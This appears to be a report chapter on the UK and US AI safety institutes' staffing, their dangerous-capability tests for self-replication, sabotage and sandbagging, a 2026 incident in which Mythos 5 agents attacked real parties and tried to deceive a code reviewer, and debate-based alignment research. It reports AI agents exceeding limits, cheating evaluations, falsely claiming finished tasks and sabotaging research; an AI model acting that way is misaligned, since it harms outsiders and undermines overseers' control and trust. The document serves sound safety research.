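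Anyone designing the tests would probably have had prior views about AI. They might choose tests that exaggerate the danger because they fear AI, or tests that miss it because they had spent years building the technology. Most people who had tested frontier models came from AI companies or safety nonprofits, so a rule against strong opinions would have left Raimondo with very few experienced candidates.

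Checking a researcher's work is probably better than screening their beliefs. An institute can write down in advance what would count as a dangerous result, have people who did not design the test score it, and let developers dispute its conclusions. These checks are harder to apply to national security tests than to most of NIST's work, because publishing the full set of tasks could help an attacker. Outside scientists therefore have to take more on trust, so the objection has some merit even when the researcher is careful.

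Christiano's expertise was also narrower than Kaushik's praise implies. His degrees are in mathematics and computer science, and his official biography mentions no work in chemistry or biology. He was well qualified to find out what a model could do, but he would have needed specialists from those fields to judge whether its answers would really help someone build a weapon.

### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

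Senator Ted Cruz criticized the appointment for a different reason. In a letter to Raimondo dated 1 July 2024, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he cited Christiano as an example of an official "closely tied to the companies that already dominate the industry", pointing to his former job at OpenAI. Cruz also described Christiano as the head of the institute, but Kelly held that post.

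Cruz had a theory that connected the charge of being too frightened of AI with the charge of being too close to AI companies. He believed that Biden's order would protect established companies by burdening new ones with rules and reporting duties. On this view, officials who warn of catastrophe help large AI companies whether they intend to or not. There would have to be evidence that the warnings were serving that purpose, and an old job at OpenAI is not enough.

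Christiano's seat on Anthropic's trust was a more concrete conflict. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, but they can appoint and remove a growing share of its directors, and the company expected them to choose a majority within four years. A federal official could hardly test Anthropic's models while helping to choose its board. Christiano left the trust in April 2024 to take the government job, according to the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

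That ended the formal conflict, but it could not remove friendships or loyalties, and financial disclosure would not reveal them. In a job notice for a technical post at the institute, NIST required whoever was hired to file a disclosure form within 30 days of starting and every year after that. The form is confidential, so the public has to trust that NIST reads it carefully. The House of Lords committee made much the same complaint about the secrecy over Hogarth's investments.

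### The possible grant to RAND

The dispute over RAND had begun four months before Christiano's appointment. On 2 November 2023, three days after Biden signed his executive order, NIST staff told aides to the House Science Committee that the agency intended to fund AI safety research at two outside groups. NIST apparently planned to award the grants without a competition or public notice. It did not mention them at a public listening session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

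The committee's Republican spokeswoman, Heather Vaughan, gave Politico this account for *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. On 14 December six committee members, including Frank Lucas, the Republican chair, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, wrote to NIST to object to the lack of transparency and the failure to announce a competition. They also criticized the quality of research from outside AI safety groups, which they said often "hide behind secrecy" and offer no evidence for their claims.

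The letter did not name the two groups. An AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, both speaking anonymously, told Politico that RAND was one of them. A footnote in the letter makes this more plausible, because it cites a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as a worrying example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. Vaughan would not confirm or deny that the letter was about RAND.

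RAND's connection to effective altruism was partly financial. Open Philanthropy had given it more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity earlier that year. Politico also counted RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, among effective altruists. He and Christiano both served on Anthropic's trust until that December, when Matheny left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. These overlaps are a good reason to hold an open competition, though they do not prove that anyone arranged a favour.

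The anonymous policy specialist objected more broadly that the existential risk community "does not meet measurement science" and uses no benchmarks. This was too sweeping, because ARC Evals had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But researchers also have to show that test scores are repeatable and predict what a model can do outside the test, and little of that work existed in 2023.

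NIST replied that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no decisions. In March 2024 VentureBeat still described the RAND grant as potential. The complaint about procedure is much better supported than the claim of a staff revolt, because it comes from a signed letter and a named spokeswoman. An open competition would have resolved most of that complaint. RAND might still have won, but its rivals could have applied and Congress could have seen the reasons for the choice.

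### Routes into the US institute

Outside specialists can enter US federal service by direct appointment, temporary exchange, or an externally funded fellowship. These routes differ in who employs the specialist and who pays, though critics often treat them as one. The institute used some routes more than others.

A direct appointment makes the specialist a federal employee. NIST advertised the technical post, an "IT Specialist (AI)" who would evaluate models and attack their safeguards, under direct-hire authority. This authority lets an agency skip parts of the normal competition when it has a severe shortage of candidates. Everyone who meets the minimum requirements goes forward to the selecting official, without rating, ranking or the usual preference for military veterans. NIST could extend the appointment to as long as four years without another competition.

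The notice required specialised experience rather than a particular degree, and unpaid work counted towards it. These terms would suit a researcher who had learned to test models at a small nonprofit. They also gave the selecting official wide discretion, much as the UK institute's search for "specific people we want" did.

NIST probably hired Christiano by direct appointment. The "(Fed)" tag in the title of his staff page, NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), suggests that he was a federal employee rather than a visiting associate. The page does not identify the hiring authority NIST used, so it cannot show whether anyone rushed the process. Even if VentureBeat's source was right about the speed, a quick selection with little consultation could have been lawful.

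The exchange route depends on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets a university or nonprofit lend an employee to an agency for a limited time, usually while continuing to pay the salary. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Matheny used this route to bring Benjamin Buchanan from Georgetown University into the White House. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university every month. The two men had worked at the same Georgetown research centre, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021 and had almost no other funding.

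Critics see a conflict of interest in such arrangements, because the official may expect to return to an employer whose donors care about the policy. Buchanan replied that he had complied with every ethics rule and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The documents show how the exchange worked, and the monthly reimbursements mean the public ultimately paid for his work. The documents do not show that a donor directed that work, and they have no bearing on how US AISI chose its staff.

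Cruz's letter was more about the exchange route than Christiano. He noted that agencies do not have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office, so Congress cannot easily count them. The White House had announced 150 AI hires by April 2024, which he thought was too few to meet all of the order's deadlines. He suspected that borrowed staff had done the rest of the work. This was a guess, but he reasonably asked Commerce to list everyone working there under the exchange law or similar programmes.

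US AISI used the exchange route at least once, for Adam Russell, an anthropologist with a career in defence research. *Adam Russell*, his biography at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, says he served at Commerce under the exchange law to help set up US AISI. Reich was on public service leave from Stanford, which may or may not have been the same arrangement. Russell's is the only confirmed exchange, and Christiano, the alignment researcher, seems to have been an ordinary federal employee.

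Externally funded fellowships are the hiring route that most alarms critics of effective altruism. The exchange law also allows a nonprofit to pay a fellow's salary during a government placement, and Horizon has used it to place fellows in Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not select fellows for their ideology, and lets the host office decide what they do.

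One Horizon fellow worked at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that controls exports, but US AISI belonged to a different part of the department. TechCongress, another nonprofit, offered a single round of year-long AI safety fellowships in federal agencies and named Commerce as a possible host. According to TechCongress' *AI Safety Fellowship*, the fellowships were to begin in August or September 2024, and one of their aims was to address the present risks of AI. Neither programme has a confirmed placement at the institute.

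| Route | Who pays | Known use at US AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Direct appointment | The agency | Technical vacancies, and probably Christiano |
| Temporary exchange | The home employer, sometimes with federal reimbursement | Russell |
| Externally funded fellowship | A nonprofit | None confirmed |

There is little evidence about junior staff at either institute, and a full list like the one Cruz requested might change the table. Based on what is known, the common charge that donors were paying for safety researchers inside government does not apply to Christiano.

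Under its later names, the institute has continued to offer several ways to work there or collaborate with it, though far fewer by the end of September 2026. In December 2025 NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited specialists to register for federal jobs, guest researcher posts and collaborations with nonprofits. By the end of the following September, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams, none of which was hiring, and limited employment to US citizens. One team, which measures how AI systems perform in real use, still accepted research associates through a National Academies programme with application rounds in February and August.

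## How ideas about catastrophic risk became government tests of AI models

Safety researchers brought the two governments their worries about AI and a method for testing models. The method turns a story about how AI could cause a disaster into tasks that a model either completes or fails. UK AISI has used it to test for one of the safety community's most distinctive fears, an AI system that copies itself beyond anyone's control.

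### From threat model to test

A threat model describes, step by step, how an AI system could cause a given harm. Each step requires an ability, which testers check for with one or more tasks. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. When a model fails the tasks, testers can argue that it could not yet cause the harm. The results can go into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. In November 2024 UK AISI published a template for safety cases that argue a model lacks the ability to cause harm, using cyberattacks as the example.

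If a harm requires four abilities, a model that lacks any one of them cannot cause it, but a model that has all four may still fail to combine them, or someone may stop it halfway. A model's failure on tasks that test these abilities is therefore better evidence of safety than its success would be of danger.

Even so, a failure proves little unless three assumptions hold. The threat model must not miss an easier route to the harm, because failing at A₃ does not matter if the AI model can cause the harm without it. The tasks must be no harder than the real steps. Simplified tasks help here, since a model that cannot open an account on a mock website probably cannot open one on a real site. Finally, the model must have failed because it lacked the ability, which has been the hardest assumption to defend.

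### ARC Evals and autonomous replication

An AI model normally runs on computers that its developer owns or rents, so the developer can switch it off. But if the model obtained money, rented its own computers and installed copies of itself on them, shutting down the original would leave the copies running, and finding them all might be very difficult.

ARC Evals tried to measure how close models were to replicating autonomously. OpenAI gave the group early access to GPT-4, and ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at this. The experiments were preliminary and used a model without task-specific fine-tuning, which is further training on relevant examples.

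Later in 2023, the group published a fuller account, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, which Christiano co-wrote. The paper defines "autonomous replication and adaptation" as an agent's ability to acquire resources, create copies of itself and adapt to new challenges in the wild. The definition includes adaptation because a copy that stops at the first unexpected error poses little threat.

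The researchers built four simple agents, each a language model with tools that let it act on a computer, and gave them 12 tasks. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), which credits the group with proposing the threat model, lists two of the coding tasks: writing another language model agent, and writing a script that restarts an agent whenever its machine restarts. Both are routine programming work and matter here only as steps in the larger scenario. The agents completed only the easiest of the 12 tasks.

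ARC Evals warned that its results put no upper limit on the risk of replication, partly because more training could make the same model a much more capable agent. *ARC Evals new report*, the announcement on the Alignment Forum, presented the work as a pilot study for the evaluations that larger models would need. Anthropic adapted the threat model for its own use, with more emphasis on exploiting software vulnerabilities and deceiving people.

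The Frontier AI Taskforce cited these replication tests when it made ARC Evals a partner, but did not say whether the group would supply tasks, run tests or only give advice. By April 2024 the AI Safety Institute was testing publicly available models on "autonomous systems" as well as cyber, chemical and biological abilities.

### The UK's replication benchmark

The institute published its own benchmark, *RepliBench*, in spring 2025. The designers adapted fault tree analysis, a safety engineering method that starts with an accident and works back through everything that would have to happen first. They identified four abilities that a model would need in order to replicate, then divided each into smaller parts until they reached something they could test. This gave them 20 evaluations, each a family of related tasks. AISI's post lists 65 individual tasks in its text and 86 in a figure caption.

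| Ability | Example task | How the best models did |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Struggled against more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Sign up for a cloud computing account | Did well with computing providers and cryptocurrency, but failed an identity check |
| Replicating onto computers | Set up copies that can in turn set up more copies | Struggled |
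| Persistence | Run a system for controlling a network of machines | Struggled |

UK AISI tested seven frontier models in a sealed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible. None could perform every component. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when it faced only the hardest variants.

Those scores can make models look more reliable than they are, because the institute used pass@10, which counts a model as successful if at least one of ten attempts works. A model with a 6.7% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 50% chance of passing. Whether pass@10 is too generous depends on the step. A model could probably try many times to rent a server, but it might get only one chance to steal its own weights before somebody noticed.

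The institute concluded that "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate." It did not claim that a model able to perform them all could replicate. The identity check shows why this argument depends on the threat model. No model fooled the check, which would keep the models out of ordinary banking unless a human helped. But the same models could handle cryptocurrency, so they could avoid the check by using a provider that accepted it without verifying identities. The institute also expected the check to become a weaker barrier, because better image generators had come out since the tests.

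The title of the paper that credits ARC Evals with the threat model says that AI systems had already replicated themselves in 2025. This does not necessarily contradict UK AISI, because a model that can start a copy of itself on a machine it already controls has only one of the four abilities. It would still need to get its weights out, pay for computers and avoid being shut down.

Scores were higher in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which used 11 of the 20 evaluations to compare models over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. These figures are average success rates, a stricter measure than the pass@10 used for the earlier scores, so the two sets aren't directly comparable. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI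 finds* described self-replication as a particularly concerning area of improvement.

A model that succeeded 60% of the time at each of four independent stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴), so a 60% average does not mean a 60% chance of replicating. Uneven scores with the same average would lower this figure, and the models were still much better at obtaining money and computing power than at the later stages. A real attempt would also have to go undetected, although a model could retry some steps. The institute judged real-world success unlikely and had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

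The link from ARC Evals to the government benchmark is well documented for the threat and the general method, but weaker for the tasks. UK AISI described its 20 evaluations as novel and broader than earlier tests, which had checked only some aspects of replication. The safety community mainly gave the government the idea that replication was worth measuring and a way to break it into parts. By the end of 2025, the idea no longer depended on the people who had brought it. Adam Beaumont, the director who came from GCHQ, listed the benchmark among the year's achievements (Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*).

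### How the UK programme divided its work

Replication is a small part of what UK AISI tests. According to techUK (2024), the first plan for pre-deployment testing had four areas: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. These areas came from a government paper on frontier risks that preceded the Bletchley summit. Misuse means harm that people do with a model's help, and the institute soon split it into two categories, one for cyberattacks and one for chemistry and biology.

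AISI used a range of methods from the start. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* describes automated question sets as "broad but shallow", useful mainly for deciding what to examine more closely. Experts then probe the model and try to break its safeguards. In the most expensive method, the human uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a harmful task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. The comparison is important because a chatbot adds little danger if it only repeats what a search engine would have found.

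The Trends Report compiled two years of results from more than 30 models. The right-hand column below includes only connections supported by the institute's publications or its partnership with ARC Evals.

| Area | A result from the Trends Report | Link to safety-community work |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | Non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people using only the internet | None documented |
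| Cyber | The best models completed apprentice-level tasks 50% of the time, up from under 9% in late 2023 | A METR method for measuring progress |
| Autonomy and loss of control | Success on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% to over 40% in less than two years | ARC Evals' replication threat model |
| Safeguards | Testers found a way past the defences of every system | None documented |
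| Societal impacts | A third of people surveyed in the UK had used AI for emotional support or social interaction | None documented |

The institute's cyber tests include capture-the-flag exercises, common in the security profession, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The institute grades their difficulty by the years of experience a person would need. It also adopted a method from METR, formerly ARC Evals, of measuring how long tasks take a human expert and then finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was doubling roughly every eight months.

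In chemistry and biology, UK AISI compares models with people who hold PhDs and reports the difference as a relative percentage. When it reported that models beat biologists by up to 60%, the biologists had scored 38% on deliberately hard questions, so the best models scored about 61%.

The safeguard tests show that the companies made more progress than the finding alone suggests. Two leading systems came out six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the first one's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the second's. Protections were often much weaker in other systems, and against other kinds of dangerous request to the same model.

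By 2026 some of these results were out of date. The Trends Report found that models could increasingly complete the easiest of the first three stages in a nine-stage simulated cyberattack, but rarely the other two. By early May 2026, two models had completed one of UK AISI's multi-step attack simulations, the second being OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July the institute found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

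The safety community influenced the institute's alignment tests more than its other tests. Capability tests check whether a model could do something harmful, while alignment tests check whether it would. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute reported on tests in which three Anthropic models acted as research assistants in a simulated AI company and had opportunities to sabotage the development of future systems. This scenario comes directly from alignment research, and few people outside that field had considered what an AI might do to its successors.

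In April 2026 the AI Security Institute used a harder version of the test, in which the model could continue sabotage already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 never did. The institute advised caution about these numbers because its tests covered only some kinds of misbehaviour and models were getting better at detecting evaluations.

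### The US guidance and the joint tests

In July 2024 US AISI issued draft guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, and revised it in January 2025. The guidance follows much the same steps as the UK tests. It recommends that developers write down who might misuse a model and how, estimate whether a planned model will have the abilities needed for that misuse, measure those abilities once the model exists, and release it only when the remaining risk is acceptable.

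The guidance's threat models all involve a person with bad intentions. They include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and sexual images of children. The guidance leaves out harm that a model might cause without such a person, including loss of control. Biden's executive order had already addressed that risk by defining dual-use foundation models partly by their potential to evade human control through deception. The institute seems to have chosen a narrower subject on which it could give practical advice.

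The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together. UK AISI lists two joint pre-deployment evaluations that year, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. Both covered biology, cyber, and software and AI development, and the Claude evaluation also covered safeguards. Neither had a separate category for self-replication, sabotage or deception.

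The tests of software and AI development came closest to the community's concerns about autonomy. A model that can improve other models might speed up AI progress until people can no longer keep up, and the same skills would help a model that was trying to replicate itself. But the tests measured engineering ability, which has many ordinary uses, so even an official with no interest in the risk of AI takeover would have good reason to want the results. This probably helped two governments with different priorities agree on the tests.

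### Weak elicitation and models that recognise a test

The main technical objection to all these tests is that a low score may reflect the testers' methods more than the model's abilities. Getting a model to perform at its best is called elicitation, and it takes skill and money. The testers have to choose the instructions, the tools and the amount of computing power, and a poor choice can make a capable model look harmless. This problem could defeat an argument from inability, which needs an upper limit on what the model can do, because a test score provides only a lower limit.

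UK AISI's own experiments support the objection. Its staff spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and work through a task in stages. The model's success rate on cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. With the better scaffold, the model also reached a 25% success rate using about 13% as much text processing as with an unoptimised one. In 2026 the institute found that raising the usual limits on computing power changed both the difficulty of the tasks agents could solve and the apparent speed of progress.

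The institute concedes much of this, acknowledging in the Trends Report that it may be underestimating what models can do because it often cannot fine-tune them, does not use the maximum computing power and does not always build a custom scaffold. To reduce the problem, it offered a bounty for new evaluations and agent scaffolds in 2024 and published a structured procedure for elicitation experiments in 2025. Some developers also let it switch off their safeguards so that refusals do not hide an ability. These reasonable steps raise the minimum ability that tests can establish, but the tests still cannot establish a maximum. A claim that a model cannot do something is safest when the model fails by a wide margin, and it needs to be rechecked whenever tools improve.

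A model that recognises the test is harder to deal with. During the replication tests, some models noticed that their surroundings were simulated and refused to continue. Others claimed to have finished tasks they had not begun. Neither result shows much about what the model could have done. A more worrying possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to hide an ability. Models can do this when told to, and can do it subtly enough to fool automated monitors.

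To check whether models were sandbagging unprompted, UK AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its past tests. It found no case of a model reasoning openly about underperforming, although a few recognised that they were being evaluated and acted differently. This is evidence only against crude sandbagging, because a model might underperform without writing down its intention. The institute has also tried probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probes worked well on small models, but both the probes and the monitors were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task.

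Tests may also overstate a model's abilities if the model cheats. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Tests are also hard to disguise. That spring, the institute placed an agent in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Despite initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

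### The July 2026 incident

Trying to get the best possible performance out of models contributed to the institute's most serious failure. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge on seven models. The institute had left internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off to see what a capable attacker might achieve. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

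In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the reviewer, who refused to approve it. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance. Its staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert, although the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

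Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports 43 Mythos runs in total, so the model overstepped in about 21% of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, or about 3%. These rates come from a single challenge in unusual conditions, so they are a poor guide to how either model behaves for ordinary customers.

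Poor test design partly explains the incident. Errors in the instructions sometimes made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the agent's limits, and nobody had explicitly told the agent to leave outsiders alone. But in some runs it had everything it needed to solve the task within those limits and exceeded them anyway. AISI (2026) therefore treated the incident as a failure of alignment as well as security in a second investigation, published on 23 October.

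For that investigation, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the evaluation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

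Mythos 5 mistook the real world for a test and behaved worse, whereas evaluators had mostly feared that models would behave better when they thought they were being tested. A model's belief that nothing is real is therefore a weak reason to discount bad behaviour in a simulation, since the model may believe the same thing outside one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

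The incident also blurred the division between misuse and loss of control. Cyber tests ordinarily measure how much a model could help a human attacker, but in the institute's test the unauthorised aims came from the model itself. UK AISI announced that it would ask METR for an independent review. METR has the relevant experience, but it was one of the Taskforce's first partners, so an outsider might prefer another reviewer.

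The institute is adding live monitoring, and its staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. These controls should protect outsiders, but they may also make the tests less realistic and so easier for a model to recognise.

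## How alignment theory became a publicly funded research programme

To make models behave well, rather than only test whether they do, alignment researchers want training methods that would still work on systems whose output people cannot check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed one of the oldest such methods, debate, in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when all three worked at OpenAI. Dario Amodei later became chief executive of Anthropic, while Irving and Christiano took senior technical posts in the British and American institutes respectively. Irving's research on debate became the starting point for a British government research agenda, which led to a grant fund of more than £27 million.

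### How a debate works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. They often can't when the answer is a long computer program or a research plan with a subtle mistake. Researchers call the search for ways around this problem scalable oversight.

In a debate, two AI systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system said the most useful true things. The winner receives a reward and the loser an equal penalty. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, training should push both systems towards honesty, because liars would usually lose.

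Their example of counting prime numbers also works on a small scale, such as counting the primes up to 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but a debater called Alice says seven. The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to check all sixteen. Alice must therefore give a count for each half of the range, and her opponent, Bob, picks the half he thinks is wrong.

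| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides it | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 at 15, 0 at 16 | 15 |

The judge checks 15, sees that it is 3 × 5, and rules against Alice. Her two counts always had to add up to the total she had just defended, so a false total forced her to give a false count for at least one half. If she had said six, Bob would have had no false count to challenge. Doubling the range adds only one step, so about thirty steps are enough for a billion numbers.

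### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, to describe the limits of this approach. They replaced the human judge with a program that must finish in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

Working alone, such a judge can answer only the questions in P, those solvable in polynomial time. If one AI system supplies an answer with a proof, the judge can handle NP, the questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that a program can check in polynomial time. With two debaters and a polynomial number of turns, the judge can decide anything in PSPACE, the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes NP, and computer scientists believe it is much larger.

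The extra power comes from the opponent's replies. Alice wins a two-turn debate about a question q if she can make a statement x that satisfies the judge H whatever reply y Bob gives. In symbols, ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all", and a polynomial number of these alternations can express any problem in PSPACE.

The result assumes that the debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy for this reason. In their one, modest experiment, two agents competed to convince an image classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, this raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. This shows that rivals can select useful evidence for a weak judge, but it may not carry over to debates where agents can make false arguments,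 because the pixels they revealed were always accurate.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Irving later hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to try debate with people, he told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours in 2026. Her debaters argued about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes fixed several weaknesses in the rules but got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could make an argument so complicated that neither side knew where it went wrong. The honest debater could say only that there must be a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able to point it out.

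Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. A fast test shows both debaters that she is wrong. But Alice divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. To find a false claim, Bob would have to factor the number, and no known algorithm does that in polynomial time, so he will probably challenge a range that contains no factor, and lose. In the count of primes up to 16, he could win only because he could check each half himself.

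*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Irving's last major debate paper before he moved to government, offered a partial solution. The 2018 result had let the honest debater compute for an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do. Under the new rules, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. The rules also avoid obfuscation, but the debaters have to write out their whole argument in a form that people can judge. For a large program, that would mean explaining how and why every piece of the code works, which would lose much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

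The paper is dated 27 November 2023. Irving accepted his job at the institute the following month, when the main problem with his method was still unsolved.

### Safety cases and the team that wrote them

At the institute, Irving's first technical responsibility was safety cases, which engineers in hazardous industries used long before anyone applied them to AI. For example, a safety case for a footbridge might claim that the bridge will be safe during a festival. The argument is that the crowd will never weigh more than five tonnes and the bridge can carry ten. The evidence is a gate that admits only 50 people at a time and a test in which engineers loaded the bridge with ten tonnes of sandbags. Critics can challenge each part separately. The gate might break, a flood might have weakened the supports since the test, or people might jump in time with the music, which the argument does not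 cover.

Once an AI system can do serious harm, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability, and needs a reason to believe that it will not do such harm. An alignment safety case is an attempt to give that reason.

Irving describes his work on such arguments in *Reflections on AISI*, an essay he published as he prepared to leave. He and his colleagues started a Safety Case Team soon after he arrived in April 2024, then split it into several teams because different risks required different work. Where developers agree on a threat and have built defences, as with chatbots that might help someone make a biological weapon, the AI Security Institute can try to break those defences. People disagree much more about whether and how an AI system would escape human control. The institute now has a safeguards team for misuse, and control and alignment teams for loss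 of control.

At first Irving spent about 80% of his technical advising on safety cases and 20% on broader matters, such as the statistics of evaluations and forecasts of AI progress. By the end the split had reversed, and he spent 20% on alignment and 80% across most of the institute's research teams. He also advised on policy. In his first few days, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul commitments, safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in May 2024.

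The alignment programme does not seem to have been the purpose of his move. He had expected to give up technical safety research and advise on policy, because he thought companies were better placed to do the research. He later called this "a bad take", writing that independent researchers had far more room than he had realised, partly because company safety teams had settled on a narrow range of strategies.

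### The alignment team's agenda

UK AISI published its alignment team's research agenda on LessWrong in May 2025. Its premise was that no known technical safeguard would remain reliable once AI passed human-level general ability. The team planned to take a promising alignment method, sketch the safety case it would need, and look for the gaps. It expected that it could restate many of these gaps as problems in established fields, such as theoretical computer science. A specialist could then solve one without mastering alignment as a whole, and the institute could pay for the work.

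The team chose honesty as its first target. Many of the ways a misaligned system could do great harm involve deceiving people, and people could ask an honest system whether a plan was dangerous. Honesty is also easier to define precisely than good behaviour in general.

The team also wanted what it called asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will produce a certain property given enough resources, such as data, training time and network capacity. It saw them as a compromise between experiments on current models, which may reveal too little about future ones, and a complete formal proof of safety, which may be impossible in practice.

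Even a successful proof would normally leave a small error rate, ε. If ε is one in a thousand, a system that answers a million questions may get a thousand wrong. Standard learning theory treats these mistakes as random, but a sufficiently advanced system with harmful goals might be able to choose which questions it gets wrong.

### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Irving's own proposal. All four authors, including Irving, worked at the institute, and Marie Buhl was also at GovAI. They imagined an AI agent, slightly better than people at research, that worked inside an AI company and might sabotage its research, for example by reporting false results. Six months later, the institute tested Anthropic's models for similar sabotage.

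In the sketch, the company trains the agent through debate and then lets it work in an offline data centre. After perhaps 12 hours, the agent returns something like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. To argue that this is safe, the company would have to defend four claims.

| Claim | Proposed support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well | A proof that good players can exist with realistic computing power, and evidence that training found them | The agent may have avoided strategies that training would reward |
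| Playing well means giving correct answers | A proof that a short debate gives the same result as examining every possible argument, and trials of human judges | Judges may share biases, and some truths are hard to defend step by step |
| The agent will behave similarly in use | Continued debate training during its work | This comes too late if one mistake can be disastrous |
| A few mistakes will not cause a disaster | The offline data centre, regular resets and extra checks on the final paper | The agent may coordinate its mistakes |

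Buhl and colleagues considered the first weakness a major gap. A model that can predict how training will change it might deliberately avoid trying certain strategies, so that training never reinforces them. They had several ideas for detecting this but no reliable method, and did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument from their sketch.

"An alignment safety case sketch based on debate" was, by its own account, the first detailed safety case sketch about alignment and the first to rely mainly on theory about training rather than test results. No company could use it to justify releasing a model. Its practical value was as a list of problems for other people to solve, and the UK institute was about to offer funding for that work.

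### A debate in which nobody has to find the flaw

The second claim required a solution to obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published one in June 2025, written partly while Irving was at the institute. They gave the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues on that subclaim until the dispute is simple enough for a person to settle.

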